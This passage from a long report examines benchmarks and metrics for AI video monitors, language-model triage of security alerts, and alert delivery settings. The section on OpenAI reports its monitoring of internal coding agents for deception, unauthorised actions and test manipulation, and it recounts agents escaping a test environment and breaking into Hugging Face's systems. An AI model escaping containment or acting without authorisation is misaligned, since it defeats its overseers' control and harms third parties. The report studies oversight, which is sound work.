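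MiniCPM-o 4.5, the only model tested in both modes, answered 25.8% of the probes correctly and reached an F1 of 20.9% online. The two measures are too different to subtract, so the five-point gap doesn't show how much the model's score drops when it must decide when to report. On sudden events such as a doorbell, for example, the model scored 18.2% in the probes and 44.2% online. On narration, its score fell from 45.9% in the probes to 6.9% online, but the probes offered multiple-choice answers, while online the model had to write its own.

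In one OVO-Bench task, the model gets a question before the video contains the evidence for an answer. The benchmark's own procedure queries the model at preset times, and BLIP-Live-Qwen scored 62.5% this way, while several models from 2024 scored about 60%. When Wang and colleagues scored the same task live, with a tolerance of two seconds and a penalty for surplus responses, SimplePro reached an F1 of 26.4%, and only 16% of its responses were both correct and on time. Different models and measures account for some of the difference, but a good score at preset times is poor evidence that a model can watch a stream.

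Performance also fell sharply as the video went on. MiniCPM-o 4.5 scored 29.1% online for events in the first minute and 0.3% for events after the third. This is probably the most worrying result in *OmniPro* for anyone planning a monitor that runs all day. The paper does not establish the cause, but if it is the model's growing history, regular pruning might help. SimplePro's F1 on OVO-Bench rose from 23.5% to 35.2% when the software kept only recent history and the list of earlier answers.

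Operators also change their instructions and ask about other things while the monitor is watching. Li and colleagues found that GPT-5.4 handled 38% of cancelled instructions correctly, the highest share among the unaided models. When a user asked an unrelated question, no unaided model got both the answer and the later response right in more than 22% of cases. Reminding the models of the original task helped a little. Storing active instructions outside the model and routing each new request helped much more with cancellations, and the full system raised Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy on them from 19% to 52%.

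### Why credit for earliness leads to constant alerting

PAUC, the original metric of ProactiveVideoQA, gives more credit for earlier answers. For each event, annotators mark a window in which a response is useful. A judge model scores each response 0, 1 or 2, and the time before the first response counts as 0.5. PAUC adds up the score over the window and divides by the maximum:

PAUC = area under the score ÷ (2 × length of the window)

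In a ten-second window, a perfect answer after two seconds gives an area of 2 × 0.5 + 8 × 2 = 17 and a PAUC of 17 ÷ 20 = 0.85. The same answer after eight seconds gives an area of 8 × 0.5 + 2 × 2 = 8 and a PAUC of 0.40. A model that never responds gets 0.25. An adjustable setting, ω (omega), can soften the penalty for delay. Most published results use ω = 0.5, which halves every delay before the calculation, so the answer after eight seconds would get 0.70.

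PAUC does not count responses outside the window, and repeating a correct answer inside it costs nothing. A model that responds every second is therefore sure to respond near the start of every window. Ranasinghe and colleagues add precision to remove this advantage:

P = useful responses ÷ all responses

PAUC-F = 2 × P × PAUC ÷ (P + PAUC)

Only the earliest correct or partly correct response in each window counts as useful. In the example with the answer after two seconds, a single response gives P = 1 and a PAUC-F of 0.92. If the model also sends nine unnecessary responses, P drops to 0.1 and PAUC-F to 0.18, while PAUC stays at 0.85.

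The researchers then let an automated search improve the prompt and memory around the same model twice, once for each metric. These are the results on first-person video:

| | Tuned for PAUC | Tuned for PAUC-F |
|---|---|---|
| PAUC | 66.6% | 37.6% |
| PAUC-F | 3.6% | 35.9% |
| Responses per event | 48 | 0.8 |
| Share of responses that were useful | 1.8% | 34.5% |
| Share of human votes | 3% | 97% |

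The votes came from ten people who compared 20 pairs of results, but the outcome was so lopsided that the small sample hardly matters. The problem also affects strong commercial models. Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 25.4% on PAUC and 0.33% on PAUC-F in the part of ProactiveVideoQA labelled VAD (usually short for video anomaly detection). These scores imply that only about one response in 600 was useful.

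PAUC-F has its own weakness, which matters more for safety. PAUC gives 0.25 for no response, so a model can miss almost every event and still score well if it rarely responds without cause. Ranasinghe and colleagues calculate that a model that reports one event in a hundred perfectly and otherwise stays silent would get a PAUC-F of 0.41. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 0.42 on ProactiveVideoQA.

Across all of ESTP-Bench, an untrained Qwen3.5 model sent 1.3 responses per instruction when 5.4 were due, so it must have missed at least three quarters of the events. It still scored 28.1%, close to the 30.5% of BLIP-Live-Qwen, which sent 4.3 responses per instruction. Anyone choosing a monitor for emergencies should ask what share of events it reported in time, separately from its overall score.

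Yao and colleagues make a different trade-off. In their metric, a miss weighs ten times as much as a false response:

SW-F1 = 2 × hits ÷ (2 × hits + 0.2 × false responses + 2 × misses)

A model that reports all ten events and adds 100 false responses scores 20 ÷ (20 + 20) = 50%, the same as a model that reports five of the ten with no false responses. The first may be better for detecting fires and the second for parking violations, but one person could hardly deal with 100 false responses for every ten events. The right weight for each monitor depends on the harm from a missed event and on the responder's time.

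### Training compared with careful prompting

SimplePro is a useful baseline for more elaborate systems. Using a four-billion-parameter model with no further training, it got 54.8% of the first responses in StreamingBench right to within two seconds. The best of the trained systems in the same comparison, SyncPro-RL, got 41.2%. In a separate paper, BLIP-Live-Qwen scored 47.6% on the same benchmark. Neither paper includes the other's system, but both report nearly identical scores for two older systems, Dispider and MMDuet2, which suggests that the scoring was the same.

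Much of the gain came from the prompt. When Wang and colleagues replaced their prompt with the one written for MMDuet2 and kept everything else the same, accuracy on StreamingBench fell from 54.8% to 42.0% and F1 on OVO-Bench fell from 35.2% to 16.4%. Memory helped greatly with successive events, but for the first response to a single event, the version without memory scored 59.2%, slightly better than the full system. A monitor that only has to raise the first alarm may therefore not need much history.

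The evidence for SimplePro is weaker on false alerts. StreamingBench stops at the first response, so it does not penalize later ones. OVO-Bench does count them, and SimplePro's lead over SyncPro-RL shrinks to one point there. On two of the three tasks there, about five in six of SimplePro's responses were wrong, mistimed or surplus. SimplePro also beats BLIP-Live-Qwen on ProactiveVideoQA, with a PAUC of 52.2% against 45.1%, but constant responses can inflate PAUC, and Wang and colleagues do not report PAUC-F.

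Ranasinghe and colleagues test training more fairly by comparing one model before and after it, using the same software. Their training raised the model's average PAUC-F on ProactiveVideoQA from 42.9% to 49.1%. Training the same model on the MMDuet2 data instead lowered it to 18.9%. Training seems to help when the examples have accurate times, but inaccurate times can make the model much worse.

Yao and colleagues report a much larger benefit from training. On their own benchmark, their trained model of eight billion parameters scored 45.8%, compared with 10.8% for the untrained original and 18.3% for GPT-5.4. But the comparison with GPT-5.4 favoured their model, which kept the last 200 seconds of video in full, while GPT-5.4 kept only ten because of limits on the commercial services. The untrained model had the same memory as the trained one, so something else must explain its low score,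 and the prompt may be partly responsible. In one of Ranasinghe and colleagues' tests, a Gemma model scored 36.0% with their tuned prompt and memory and 2.4% with another system's prompt and memory. An operator would do well to try several careful prompts before paying for training.

### Home cameras and long uneventful streams

Home cameras that send AI-written descriptions are an everyday example of such systems. Press reports say that these cameras have described brake lights as a house fire and a raccoon as a bear. In both cases the model misidentified what was in the picture, so better timing would not have helped. These reports are anecdotes, and the strangest mistakes are the most likely to be reported. They give no error rate because nobody counted the correct descriptions or the missed events.

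The benchmarks give error rates mostly for short videos in which something is sure to happen. OmniPro's videos last about three minutes on average, and the first response is due after 54 seconds. Its automated process skipped videos without a suitable event. IPIBench scores only the four seconds on either side of each event, so a model could raise false alerts throughout the rest of the video without lowering its score.

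ESTP-Bench comes closer to real monitoring. In its explicit part, the videos average 29 minutes, and the periods when a response is due add up to about 20 seconds per instruction, or 1% of the time. An untrained Gemma model sent 25.7 responses per instruction when 4.1 were due. That is at least 44 unnecessary responses an hour for one instruction on one camera, or more than 1,000 a day. Even these videos contain several awaited events per half hour, whereas a fire monitor may run for years before a fire occurs.

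The videos in OmniPro total about 66 hours. If a monitor watched that much uneventful footage without raising a false alert, we could conclude with 95% confidence only that its true rate of false alerts was below about 1.1 a day. A site running the monitor on 100 cameras could still get more than 100 false alerts a day.

Another limitation is that the source videos for OmniPro and IPIBench mainly show daily life, sport, cooking and other instruction, driving, news and films. How well a model recognises a boiling pot may not show much about how well it would recognise a gas leak or a person who has collapsed behind a machine. The timing scores can also make slow models look faster than they are. IPIBench advances the video in one-second steps, apparently without counting the time the model spends on each, so a response scored as one second late could reach a person much later than that.

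## Judging which alerts a person should see

A monitor can recognise events at the right moment and still send its responder far too many alerts. Triage is meant to prevent this, and researchers have measured it best in security operations. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) describes teams that process tens of thousands of alerts a day, of which only a tiny fraction are real break-ins. A false alert takes some of an analyst's time, but if a model wrongly closes a real one, analysts may never look at it again.

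### One alert, step by step

Tsegai and colleagues describe how their system handled a harmless alert. A detector had reported a successful login to a mail server from an address inside the company network, with a severity of 3 out of 15. The alert alone was too little to judge from, so the model gathered evidence. It could search for related alerts, follow an account or address through the logs, count alerts over time and look for rare combinations. It found seven successful logins to the same account within three minutes.

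The model then judged the logins to be an attack, with a confidence of 0.95, because they came too close together for a person typing a password. The system challenges every verdict with a separate call to the model. The objection here was that there had been no failed login and no login from outside, and that a mail program that keeps reconnecting would leave the same traces. In another call, the model weighed both sides and closed the alert.

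Most systems have no such debate and use a simple rule to turn the verdict into an action. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (Canale, 2026) tests a basic version in which software closes an alert if the model calls it benign with a confidence of at least 0.7, and forwards all others. A stricter version requires 0.9. Such a threshold only helps if verdicts with higher stated confidence are more likely to be correct. In the login example, the model gave a wrong verdict with a confidence of 0.95, and a small model that Canale trained gave 0.9 for every alert because every training example did.

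### Recall within an alert budget

A team's alert budget is the number of false alerts it can handle each day. Recall within that budget is the share of real events the team would find if it worked down from the highest-scored alert and stopped when the false alerts exceeded the budget.

Suppose five attacks, A to E, happen in one day and the budget is two false alerts. In order of score, the alerts are attack A, a false alert, attack B, attack A again, a false alert, attack C, a false alert and attack D. The system raises no alert for E. The third false alert exceeds the budget, so the team finds A, B and C but doesn't reach D. Recall within the budget is 3 ÷ 5 = 60%, although the system raises alerts for four of the five attacks (80%).

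Measuring detection within an alert budget can reverse the ranking of detection methods. In Canale's simulation, detectors that look for known attack patterns found 73% of attacks but raised 4,640 false alerts a day, and they found no attacks within a budget of ten alerts. A method that combined weak signals found 62% of attacks overall and 49% within the budget.

This measure sets the cut-off with hindsight, since the tester knows which alerts are false. Canale also set the cut-offs on three simulated periods and applied them to seven others. The best methods found almost the same share of attacks but raised more than ten false alerts a day in two to four of the seven periods.

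Accuracy, the share of all alerts judged correctly, is a much poorer guide. In *Before You Hand Over the Wheel*, Jajodia, Sultana and colleagues (2026) gave four models alerts together with the recorded network traffic behind them. On 50 real and 50 false alerts, OpenAI's GPT-5 was 98% accurate, recognising all the false alerts and 48 of the real ones. On a second set of 5 real and 30 false alerts, its accuracy was almost the same, at 97.1%, but it missed one of the five real alerts. Five real alerts are also far too few to estimate recall, since finding four of them is compatible with a true recall anywhere between 28% and 99%.

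DeepSeek-Reasoner also found four of the five real alerts in the second set. Its accuracy was 85.7%, the same as that of a program that closed every alert.

A balanced test set also hides how many false alerts a team would receive in practice. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 96% on it, finding all 50 real alerts and wrongly forwarding 4 of the 50 false ones. At that 8% error rate, a team with 10,000 harmless alerts a day would receive 800 of them. GPT-5 forwarded none of the 80 false alerts in the two sets, but that result is compatible with a true error rate of up to 3.7%, or 370 a day. To show with 95% confidence that a system would forward no more than ten of those 10,000, a tester would need to run it on about 3,000 harmless alerts without a mistake.

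### A simulation in which the model closed real attacks

Canale built a simulated company modelled on Google's published descriptions of its systems. It has 200 employees, 343 devices and 35 kinds of log, which record about 415,000 events a day. Canale added 26 types of attack, along with harmless activity that resembles them, such as nightly backups and emergency repairs. The simulator records which events belong to which attack, so Canale could count what each step lost.

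Detectors first turn events into signals. Software then combines all signals about the same person, device or service into a risk r between 0 and 1. Each new signal raises it:

r_new = 1 − (1 − r_old)(1 − w)

The weight w depends on the signal's own score s and on f, the number of times a day its rule fires:

w = s ÷ (1 + f ÷ 10)

A signal with a score of 0.9 from a rule that fires five times a day has a weight of 0.6, and one with a score of 0.8 from a rule that fires ten times a day has a weight of 0.4. If the second signal follows the first, the risk rises to 0.6 and then to 1 − 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.76. That is above 0.7, the level at which the software raises an alert if at least two signals agree. If both rules fired 90 times a day, the same scores would produce a risk of only 0.16. The risk also halves every six hours, so older signals count for less.

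In the periods Canale used to test language models, these steps reduced about 422,500 events a day to 4,732 signals and 85 alerts. The model received only the alerts, each with up to 25 of the events behind it and some facts about the people and devices involved. The detectors had raised an alert for 39 of the 73 attacks in the simulation. The table shows what was left after triage.

| Triage | False alerts a day | Detected attacks left with no alert | Share of all attacks that reached an analyst |
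|---|---|---|---|
| No model | 32.7 | | 53% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 2.7 | 17 of 39 | 30% |
| Flash-Lite, stricter closing rule | 7.3 | 11 of 39 | 38% |
| Gemini 4 | 3.3 | 12 of 39 | 37% |
| Gemini 4, with severe signals bypassing it | 2.0 | 9 of 39 | 41% |
| Gemini 4 with search tools | 9.3 | 9 of 39 | 41% |

Used alone, the two Google models removed about 90% of the false alerts. Of 59 alerts that showed part of an attack, Gemini 4 also closed 21 (36%) and Flash-Lite closed 31 (53%). Some of those attacks had another alert that stayed open, so the share of detected attacks left with no alert was lower, at 31% for Gemini 4 and 44% for Flash-Lite.

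The models apparently erred by finding innocent explanations for real attacks, much as the models in Wang's engine tests underrated faults that a simpler program had already detected. Every event they cited was real, so made-up evidence does not explain the errors. The errors don't seem to be due to chance either, since a repeat run with the same settings gave the same verdict on all 169 alerts. Canale ran Gemini 4 at a low reasoning setting, so it might do better with more time to reason.

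More information helped Flash-Lite pick out attacks. Without the tables that link accounts, people and devices, the share of attacks that still reached a person after its triage fell from 30% to 21%. With tools to search the logs, that share rose to 47%, but false alerts rose from 2.7 to 18.7 a day. Text written by an adversary can also mislead the model.

A team could reduce false alerts without a language model by raising the cut-off on the risk score. In Canale's standard simulation, cutting false alerts from 30 a day to ten this way kept roughly four fifths of the detected attacks. Gemini 4 kept about two thirds in the harder periods of the table, although it removed a larger share of the false alerts. The conditions differ too much to compare these results fairly, but anyone who adds a model at this step should first test it against a higher cut-off.

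### How a training reward can favour closing alerts

Canale also trained a small open model, Qwen3-4B, to do the triage. After one round of training on correct examples, the model wrongly closed 36% of the attack alerts of types it had not seen before. Canale then continued with reinforcement learning, in which the model earns points for its answers. All six runs made the model worse, and it wrongly closed between 43% and 86% of those alerts. When a second round of training on correct examples replaced the reinforcement learning, the figure fell to 13%.

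The points may explain the difference. Closing a false alert earned 1 point and closing an attack cost 1. Sending an attack to an analyst earned 0.5, and sending a false alert earned nothing. If p is the probability that an alert is an attack, the expected points are:

closing: (1 − p) − p = 1 − 2p

forwarding: 0.5p

Closing an alert earns the higher reward whenever p, the probability that it is an attack, is below 0.4. A model that maximized this reward would close an alert with a 39% chance of being an attack, which a security team would not want. The model would probably give lower probabilities to unfamiliar types of attack, so it would wrongly close those most often.

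Canale presents this as a hypothesis, and one result complicates it. Raising the penalty for closing an attack to 5 points lowers the break-even point to about 15%, but it clearly improved only one of the two runs and made the other slightly worse. This is partly because the training method rescales the points within each group of answers to the same alert, which can cancel the larger penalty. Each run also learned from few alerts, because in most groups every answer earned the same points.

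### Limiting what the model may close

In Canale's recommended design, the software shares risk between linked accounts, devices and services, so an attack that moves between them raises alerts in several places. Rare and severe signals go straight to an analyst, as does any alert with a risk of 0.9 or more. The model receives only the remaining alerts, and can close one only if its confidence is at least 0.9.

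Over three simulated periods, the detectors found 127 of 209 attacks (61%) and raised 17.8 false alerts a day. Of the 127 attacks, 102 reached an analyst regardless of the language model's output, which determined only whether the other 25 did. With Gemini 4 as the model, false alerts fell to 5.8 a day and all 25 still reached an analyst.

No losses in 25 cases is compatible with a true loss rate of up to 11%. When Canale generated three new periods after fixing the design, Gemini 4 left four detected attacks without an alert, and the system found 57% of attacks overall.

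Canale credits the policy that limits the model, but the measurements suggest that the quality of the alerts mattered more. In one simulated period, Gemini 4 passed alerts for 37% of attacks to a person when it received the simpler alerts and 67% when it received those with shared risk, both at 3.3 false alerts a day. Removing the limits on what the model could close would have lost only four more attacks over the three periods. Gemini 4 still closed 109 alerts that showed part of an attack, but none of those attacks was missed, because each had another alert that reached a person.

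The limits mattered more with a weaker model. After one round of training, Qwen3-4B missed 15 of the 25 attacks that depended on it, because its confidence was always 0.9, which satisfied the closing rule. After two rounds it missed none, but it let through 10.2 false alerts a day.

Unfamiliar attacks were a much bigger problem. Canale had written ten of the 26 attack types after tuning the detection rules. The system found 88% of the attacks of the older types but only 17% (14 of 81) of the newer ones. The detectors had found the same attacks before triage, so the language model lost none of them. The other 67 newer attacks never became alerts, so better triage could not have recovered them.

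A single author produced these results, using a simulation with ideal logs in which the software can always link an account to its owner. On real login records from Los Alamos National Laboratory, Canale's detection methods found the staged attacks only once, even when allowed 100 false alerts a day. The simulated company is also small, and making it ten times larger halved the recall of one of the better methods at a limit of ten false alerts a day.

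The number of attacks is also unrealistic. This company of 200 people suffers about 49 attacks a day, so most of the alerts its analysts open are real. If there were one attack a month, the same system would raise 174 false alerts a month and find an average of 0.61 attacks. With about 285 false alerts for each attack found, an analyst might well stop believing the alerts.

Canale also tested letting software act on the model's verdict without waiting for a person. The software contained 17 attacks, after a median of 8.9 minutes, and left people with six alerts a day to review. When people reviewed every alert, they contained 32 attacks, after a median of 28.7 minutes, and reviewed 76 alerts a day. Two of the software's 16 daily actions affected harmless activity. Automatic action therefore makes most sense for attacks that do their damage within the first half hour.

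### Why models close alerts too early

Tsegai and colleagues built ALERT-BENCH, a test in which the model has to find the evidence itself, whereas Canale's model was mostly given it. They replayed four days of recorded activity from a test network under a staged attack and sampled 1,247 alerts, of which 225 belonged to the attack. They then compared five common ways of using a language model, all with GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from April 2025. In the simplest, the model made a few searches and then decided. In others, it searched step by step, took a vote among three investigations, or reviewed its own answers.

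The simplest approach did best but still missed 40.4% of the attack alerts, while the worst missed 70.2%. More computation did not help, and self-review made the results worse. One review method corrected 16 wrong decisions but made 79 correct ones wrong, and another corrected 25 but made 132 wrong.

The investigation records suggest that empty search results led the models to close attack alerts by mistake. The step-by-step approach closed 98.6% of the attack alerts when none of its searches returned anything, and 30.3% when at least one did. An empty result may only mean that the model searched for the wrong address or hour, but the models treated it as a sign that nothing had happened. This does not prove that empty results caused the errors, because harder cases may also produce more empty searches. Four of the five approaches also found less evidence before closing an alert than before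 forwarding one, even though nobody checks the decision to close.

Tsegai and colleagues designed AIDA, the system in the login example, to correct these habits. It records an empty search as a gap in the evidence. It closes an alert only when it has either positive evidence of a harmless cause or a sufficiently complete search. One model role investigates and commits to a verdict, another challenges the verdict without seeing the investigator's reasoning, and a judge decides. On the same alerts, also with GPT-4.1, AIDA missed 7 of the 225 attack alerts (3.1%) and wrongly forwarded 12 of the 1,022 harmless ones (1.2%). It sent 18.4% of all alerts to analysts, close to the 18.0% that were real attacks.

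The debate contributed less than AIDA's design suggests. The judge overturned the investigator 31 times, each time closing a harmless alert that the investigator would have forwarded, so it caught no attacks that the investigator had missed. In a smaller test with 300 alerts, the investigator alone found as many attacks as the full system and used less than a fifth of the text, but raised five false alerts instead of one. Most of the improvement must therefore come from how the investigator searched. Only ten of AIDA's 225 attack investigations included a search that returned nothing, compared with at least 97 for every other approach. The researchers had adjusted AIDA's instructions on 170 other alerts from the same staged attack, which may have helped.

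The test may also be easier than it looks. All 220 alerts from two rules about failed web requests belonged to the attack. Someone who knew this could forward only the alerts from those two rules and find 97.8% of the attack alerts with no false alerts, slightly better than AIDA. There is little evidence outside those two rules. AIDA missed all three alerts about service scanning and one of the two in which the attacker gained higher privileges, probably the most serious step.

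All 225 alerts also came from one attack. Even the approach that missed 70.2% of them forwarded 67, so an analyst would almost certainly have learned that something was wrong. Canale's count of whole attacks is closer to what a security team needs to know. In a second staged attack with fewer alerts, AIDA found 19 of 20 attack alerts and raised two false ones. This is encouraging, but the data come from the same family of recordings.

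At AIDA's error rate, a team with 10,000 harmless alerts a day would receive about 117 of them, far over a budget of ten. AIDA costs about $0.11 and takes 12.7 seconds per alert, so processing 10,000 a day would cost roughly $1,100 and require two copies running in parallel. A cheaper model can be enough, depending on which one the team chooses. In the 300-alert test, a Qwen3.5 model with nine billion parameters matched GPT-4.1, while Llama 3.1 with eight billion found only 9% of the attack alerts.

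### Alerts from working security teams

*CORTEX* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2025) uses several thousand investigations from working security teams, which makes its data more realistic than data from a staged attack. Its system divides the work among several models. One chooses which checks an alert needs, others run those checks on the company's records, and another combines the findings. The system forwards the alert if any check finds grounds for concern.

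Compared with a single model that had the same tools, CORTEX lowered the false-positive rate from 24.9% to 14.2% and raised the F1 score for alerts that needed action from 0.66 to 0.78. The median time per alert also rose, from 45 to 152 seconds, mainly because the models exchanged so much text. An extra two minutes hardly matters if an analyst takes an hour to reach the alert, but it could use up most of the available time if a response is needed quickly.

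It is hard to tell how many attacks CORTEX misses, because Wei and colleagues list recall among their measures but give only F1 in their main results. An F1 of 0.78 is compatible with any recall from 64% upwards. Their definition of the false-positive rate is also unclear. If it means the share of harmless alerts that the system forwards, CORTEX would forward 1,420 out of 10,000 harmless alerts a day. The real alerts may simply be harder to judge than those in ALERT-BENCH, where a single rule number revealed so much about the correct judgement.

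### OpenAI's review of its own coding agents

In October 2026, OpenAI described using the same kind of triage to watch its own AI agents, including Codex, which writes and runs code. According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents From Taking Unauthorised Actions*, a model reviews the recent conversations, reasoning and tool use of OpenAI's internal Codex agents for deception, unauthorised actions and attempts to manipulate tests. If it flags something, an investigating agent reads the wider record and can run code to check the evidence. The system alerts human responders if the case may need intervention.

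The review happens at the end of each agent turn and whenever the agent summarises its earlier work to save space. An agent on a long turn could therefore do damage well before the first check. OpenAI is moving towards checks at least every 30 minutes, which would limit that delay but still be too slow to stop an action that takes seconds.

For other activity, small classifiers first scan the internal signals of the model being watched, and OpenAI also has the reviewing model check a random 5% of the activity they clear. With little extra review, this gives an estimate of how many problems the classifiers miss. If the sample contained three real problems, the classifiers probably missed about 60 in total. A security team could do the same by having an analyst read a random share of the alerts its model has closed.

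Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports how quickly OpenAI's monitoring system responded in two cases. In September 2026, a model in training reached the live internet through a configuration error. The system flagged this within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, while training was still running. OpenAI also replayed the record of an earlier incident, in which its agents escaped from a closed test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In the replay, the new system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the escape, more than 30 hours before the break-in.

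Both figures come from OpenAI, and the replay tested the system on an incident its designers already knew about. The September case is better evidence, because the system caught it live and a person responded. But two successes cannot show how many incidents the system misses, or how many false alerts responders have to read for each real one.

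## Delivering, repeating and cancelling an alert

After an alert passes triage, ordinary software determines when to send it, how often to repeat it and which channel to use. Poor settings can delay a correct alert by several minutes. A false alert can still do harm after someone has cancelled it, as happened at a school in Maryland in 2025.

### How a waiting period can hide a second fire

For each combination of camera and question, Intel's live-video application stores the time of its last action, the model's previous answer, and the number of consecutive YES answers. It uses that number to determine when an alert moves to a higher tier with additional tools, and the time of the last action to determine when the cooldown after it ends.

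Suppose a warehouse camera delivers a frame every ten seconds. The software sends a message once the model has answered YES at least three times in a row, and each message starts a five-minute cooldown.

| Time | What the camera shows | Answer | YES in a row | What the software does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14:00:00 | Steam from a cleaning machine | YES | 1 | Logs it |
| 14:00:10 | Nothing unusual | NO | 0 | Resets the counter |
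| 14:03:00 | Smoke from a waste bin | YES | 1 | Logs it |
| 14:03:20 | Smoke from the bin | YES | 3 | Sends a message and starts the cooldown |
| 14:04:30 | Nothing unusual, as a guard has put out the fire | NO | 0 | Resets the counter |
| 14:05:00 | Smoke from a forklift battery | YES | 1 | Logs it |
| 14:05:20 | More smoke from the battery | YES | 3 | Sends nothing because of the cooldown |
| 14:08:20 | Flames | YES | 21 | Sends a message |

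The counter prevented a message about steam but delayed the one about the bin by 20 seconds. The cooldown stopped the software from sending the guard repeated messages about a fire he already knew of, but it also delayed the message about the battery by three minutes. The software treated the second fire as a repeat of the first because both produced the same answer to the same question on the same camera. A fire on another camera would have had its own cooldown.

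With a one-minute cooldown, the guard would have received one extra message about the bin, and the message about the battery would have gone out at 14:05:20. But if a lamp kept causing false detections for an hour, a one-minute cooldown would allow about 60 false messages and a five-minute one about 12.

In this example, removing the counter to save 20 seconds would have delayed the first message about the bin. The steam would have triggered a message and started a cooldown that lasted until 14:05:00, so the message about the bin would have gone out two minutes after the smoke appeared.

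A better rule might end the cooldown early after three NO answers in a row. The guard would then have heard about the battery at 14:05:20. This rule still fails if the second fire starts while the first is burning, since the model never returns NO in between. To catch the second fire, the software could send the model both the frame from the last message and the new frame, and ask whether the new one shows another fire.

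Small details in the code can also block a message. In Intel's example configuration, the first YES triggers a log entry. If that entry starts the cooldown, and the cooldown also blocks promotion, the third YES won't send a message. If the software promotes an alert only when the count is exactly three, and the count reaches three during a cooldown, no message will follow even if the fire keeps burning. If a failed delivery starts the cooldown, one network fault can block the alert for five minutes. Intel's guide doesn't specify what happens in these cases, so an installer should test each of them.

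### What each extra confirmation costs

The 20-second delay assumes that the model returns YES for every frame that shows the fire. If it does so only with probability p, and the answers are independent, the average number of frames until it has returned YES N times in a row is:

(1 − p^N) ÷ ((1 − p) × p^N)

The table converts this into the average wait after the first frame that shows the fire, assuming one frame every ten seconds. The last column assumes the model wrongly returns YES for 1% of the 8,640 frames a camera delivers each day, and there is no cooldown.

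| YES answers required | Wait if p = 0.9 | Wait if p = 0.7 | Wait if p = 0.5 | False messages a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 second | 4 seconds | 10 seconds | 86 |
| 2 | 13 seconds | 25 seconds | 50 seconds | 0.9 |
| 3 | 27 seconds | 54 seconds | 130 seconds | 0.009 |

The second confirmation prevents most of the false alerts here, but the third adds a long delay if the model often misses the fire. Qwen2.5-VL, which returned YES for a quarter of the frames with a visible event in Cavasin and colleagues' crime footage, would take almost 14 minutes on average to return YES three times in a row.

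The software could instead require three YES answers among the last five. If p = 0.5, it would then send a message within the first five frames half the time, compared with a quarter of the time if it required three in a row. It would also send more false messages.

In practice, errors cluster, so the counter removes fewer false messages than the table suggests. It works well against brief causes, such as a puff of steam, but hardly at all against lasting ones, such as a lamp that stays on. An installer can find suitable settings by testing several values on recorded footage.

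### Choosing the channel

With fixed rules, the same alert always goes through the same channels, which makes each route easy to test. A language model can adapt to circumstances, for example by choosing a phone call over a dashboard when the control room is empty at night. But it may also send an alert only to the log. A sensible compromise is to let the rules set the required channels and let the model add others.

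By default, Intel's application waits up to 30 seconds for the dispatch service to respond, which is longer than the delay from the counter. The service then reports which actions it carried out. Software can compare this list with the actions it requested and try another channel if an action is missing. The report shows only that a tool ran, for example that a text message went out, so an operator still has to acknowledge the alert. If nobody does in time, the system has to alert someone else.

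### What the message should contain

The responder should be able to decide without searching for more information. A useful message about the battery might read: "Possible smoke, loading bay, camera 12. First seen 14:05:00, still visible 14:05:20. Call the fire brigade? Sent only to you, not yet accepted." The message should also include the camera frames.

The time of observation matters because a message can arrive late. The alert sent at 14:08:20 should include the time the smoke became visible, 14:05:00, so that the guard knows the fire has had more than three minutes to grow. The guard also needs to know who else has received the alert and whether anyone has cancelled it. Otherwise he may do nothing because he assumes a colleague is dealing with it, or respond to an alert that a colleague has already cancelled.

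Intel's application can automatically fill in the camera, the name of the alert, the answer, the reason, the number of YES answers in a row, whether the alert has been promoted, and where to find the snapshot. An installer would have to add the time of observation, any measure of uncertainty and a list of the other recipients.

Uncertainty is the hardest part of an alert to express. A model's stated confidence can mislead, as it did in Tsegai and colleagues' login example. The past record is probably more useful, such as "4 of the last 50 alerts from this camera were real."

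A language model's account of the event can leave things out or get them wrong, as Ranasinghe and colleagues' annotators found with Gemini 3 Pro's responses to videos. Models also did badly on spatial relations in the SAFIRE fire test, so a phrase such as "behind the left container" may be wrong. Software can supply the camera's location and the time from its records, so the model only has to describe what the camera shows.

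The responder needs to see the evidence itself as well as the model's selection from it. Checking that every cited fact is real is not enough, because the Google models in Canale's simulation cited only real events when they closed alerts about attacks. For alerts based on logs, the message should also list searches that returned nothing, because Tsegai and colleagues' models often treated an empty result as proof that nothing had happened.

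### Why silence is ambiguous

When a monitor sends no alerts, the scene may be quiet or the monitor may have stopped working. The camera may also be pointing the wrong way, the model may have missed the event, or a cooldown may be holding back the message.

This ambiguity affected Antioch High School in Nashville, Tennessee, where a student shot two others in the cafeteria on 22 January 2025, killing one, and then shot himself. The school used Omnilert's gun-detection software, which is an image classifier rather than a language model. Undark's *As More Schools Turn to AI Weapons Detection, Questions Persist* (2026) reports that the software was running at the time, but the gun never came into view of the cameras that used it. There were other cameras at the location, and Omnilert has since recommended turning on gun detection on all suitable cameras. A map of the detector's coverage would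 have shown the gap beforehand.

Even with a clear view, the settings in the warehouse example would have been too slow. The student fired ten shots within 17 seconds, and the third YES comes at least 20 seconds after the first.

Heartbeats, which are regular signals that a system is still running, can reveal that a monitor has stopped, but each kind covers only part of the system. For example, the signal that keeps Intel's dashboard connected goes out every 15 seconds and could continue while the model is down. The result the application publishes after each frame is better evidence that the monitor is working.

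| Signal or test | What it confirms | What can still be broken |
|---|---|---|
| Regular signal to the dashboard | The dashboard's connection | The camera, the model and delivery |
| A recent result from each camera | The software is analysing frames and getting answers | A blocked lens, a model that always returns NO, and delivery |
| A recorded fire played into the system | The model recognises that fire and the message arrives | The camera and its view |
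| A staged event in front of the camera | The whole route, if the responder acknowledges the alert | Detection of events that look different |

People are bad at noticing that a routine message has failed to arrive, so a separate computer should check for the monitor's heartbeat messages and raise an alert when several are missing. This computer needs its own power supply and its own way of reaching the responder, because a fault that stops the monitor may otherwise stop the warning too.

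Test events find faults that heartbeats miss. If such faults occur f times a year and a test runs every T days, each fault lasts T ÷ 2 days on average before a test finds it, so the monitor is out of action for about f × T ÷ 2 days a year. With two faults a year, the monitor is out of action for about seven days a year if tests are weekly and one day if they are daily. Daily tests can run automatically with a recorded clip, while staged events that involve the responder can happen less often. The message should be clearly marked as a test so that it doesn't become another false alert.

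### A cancelled alert at Kenwood High School

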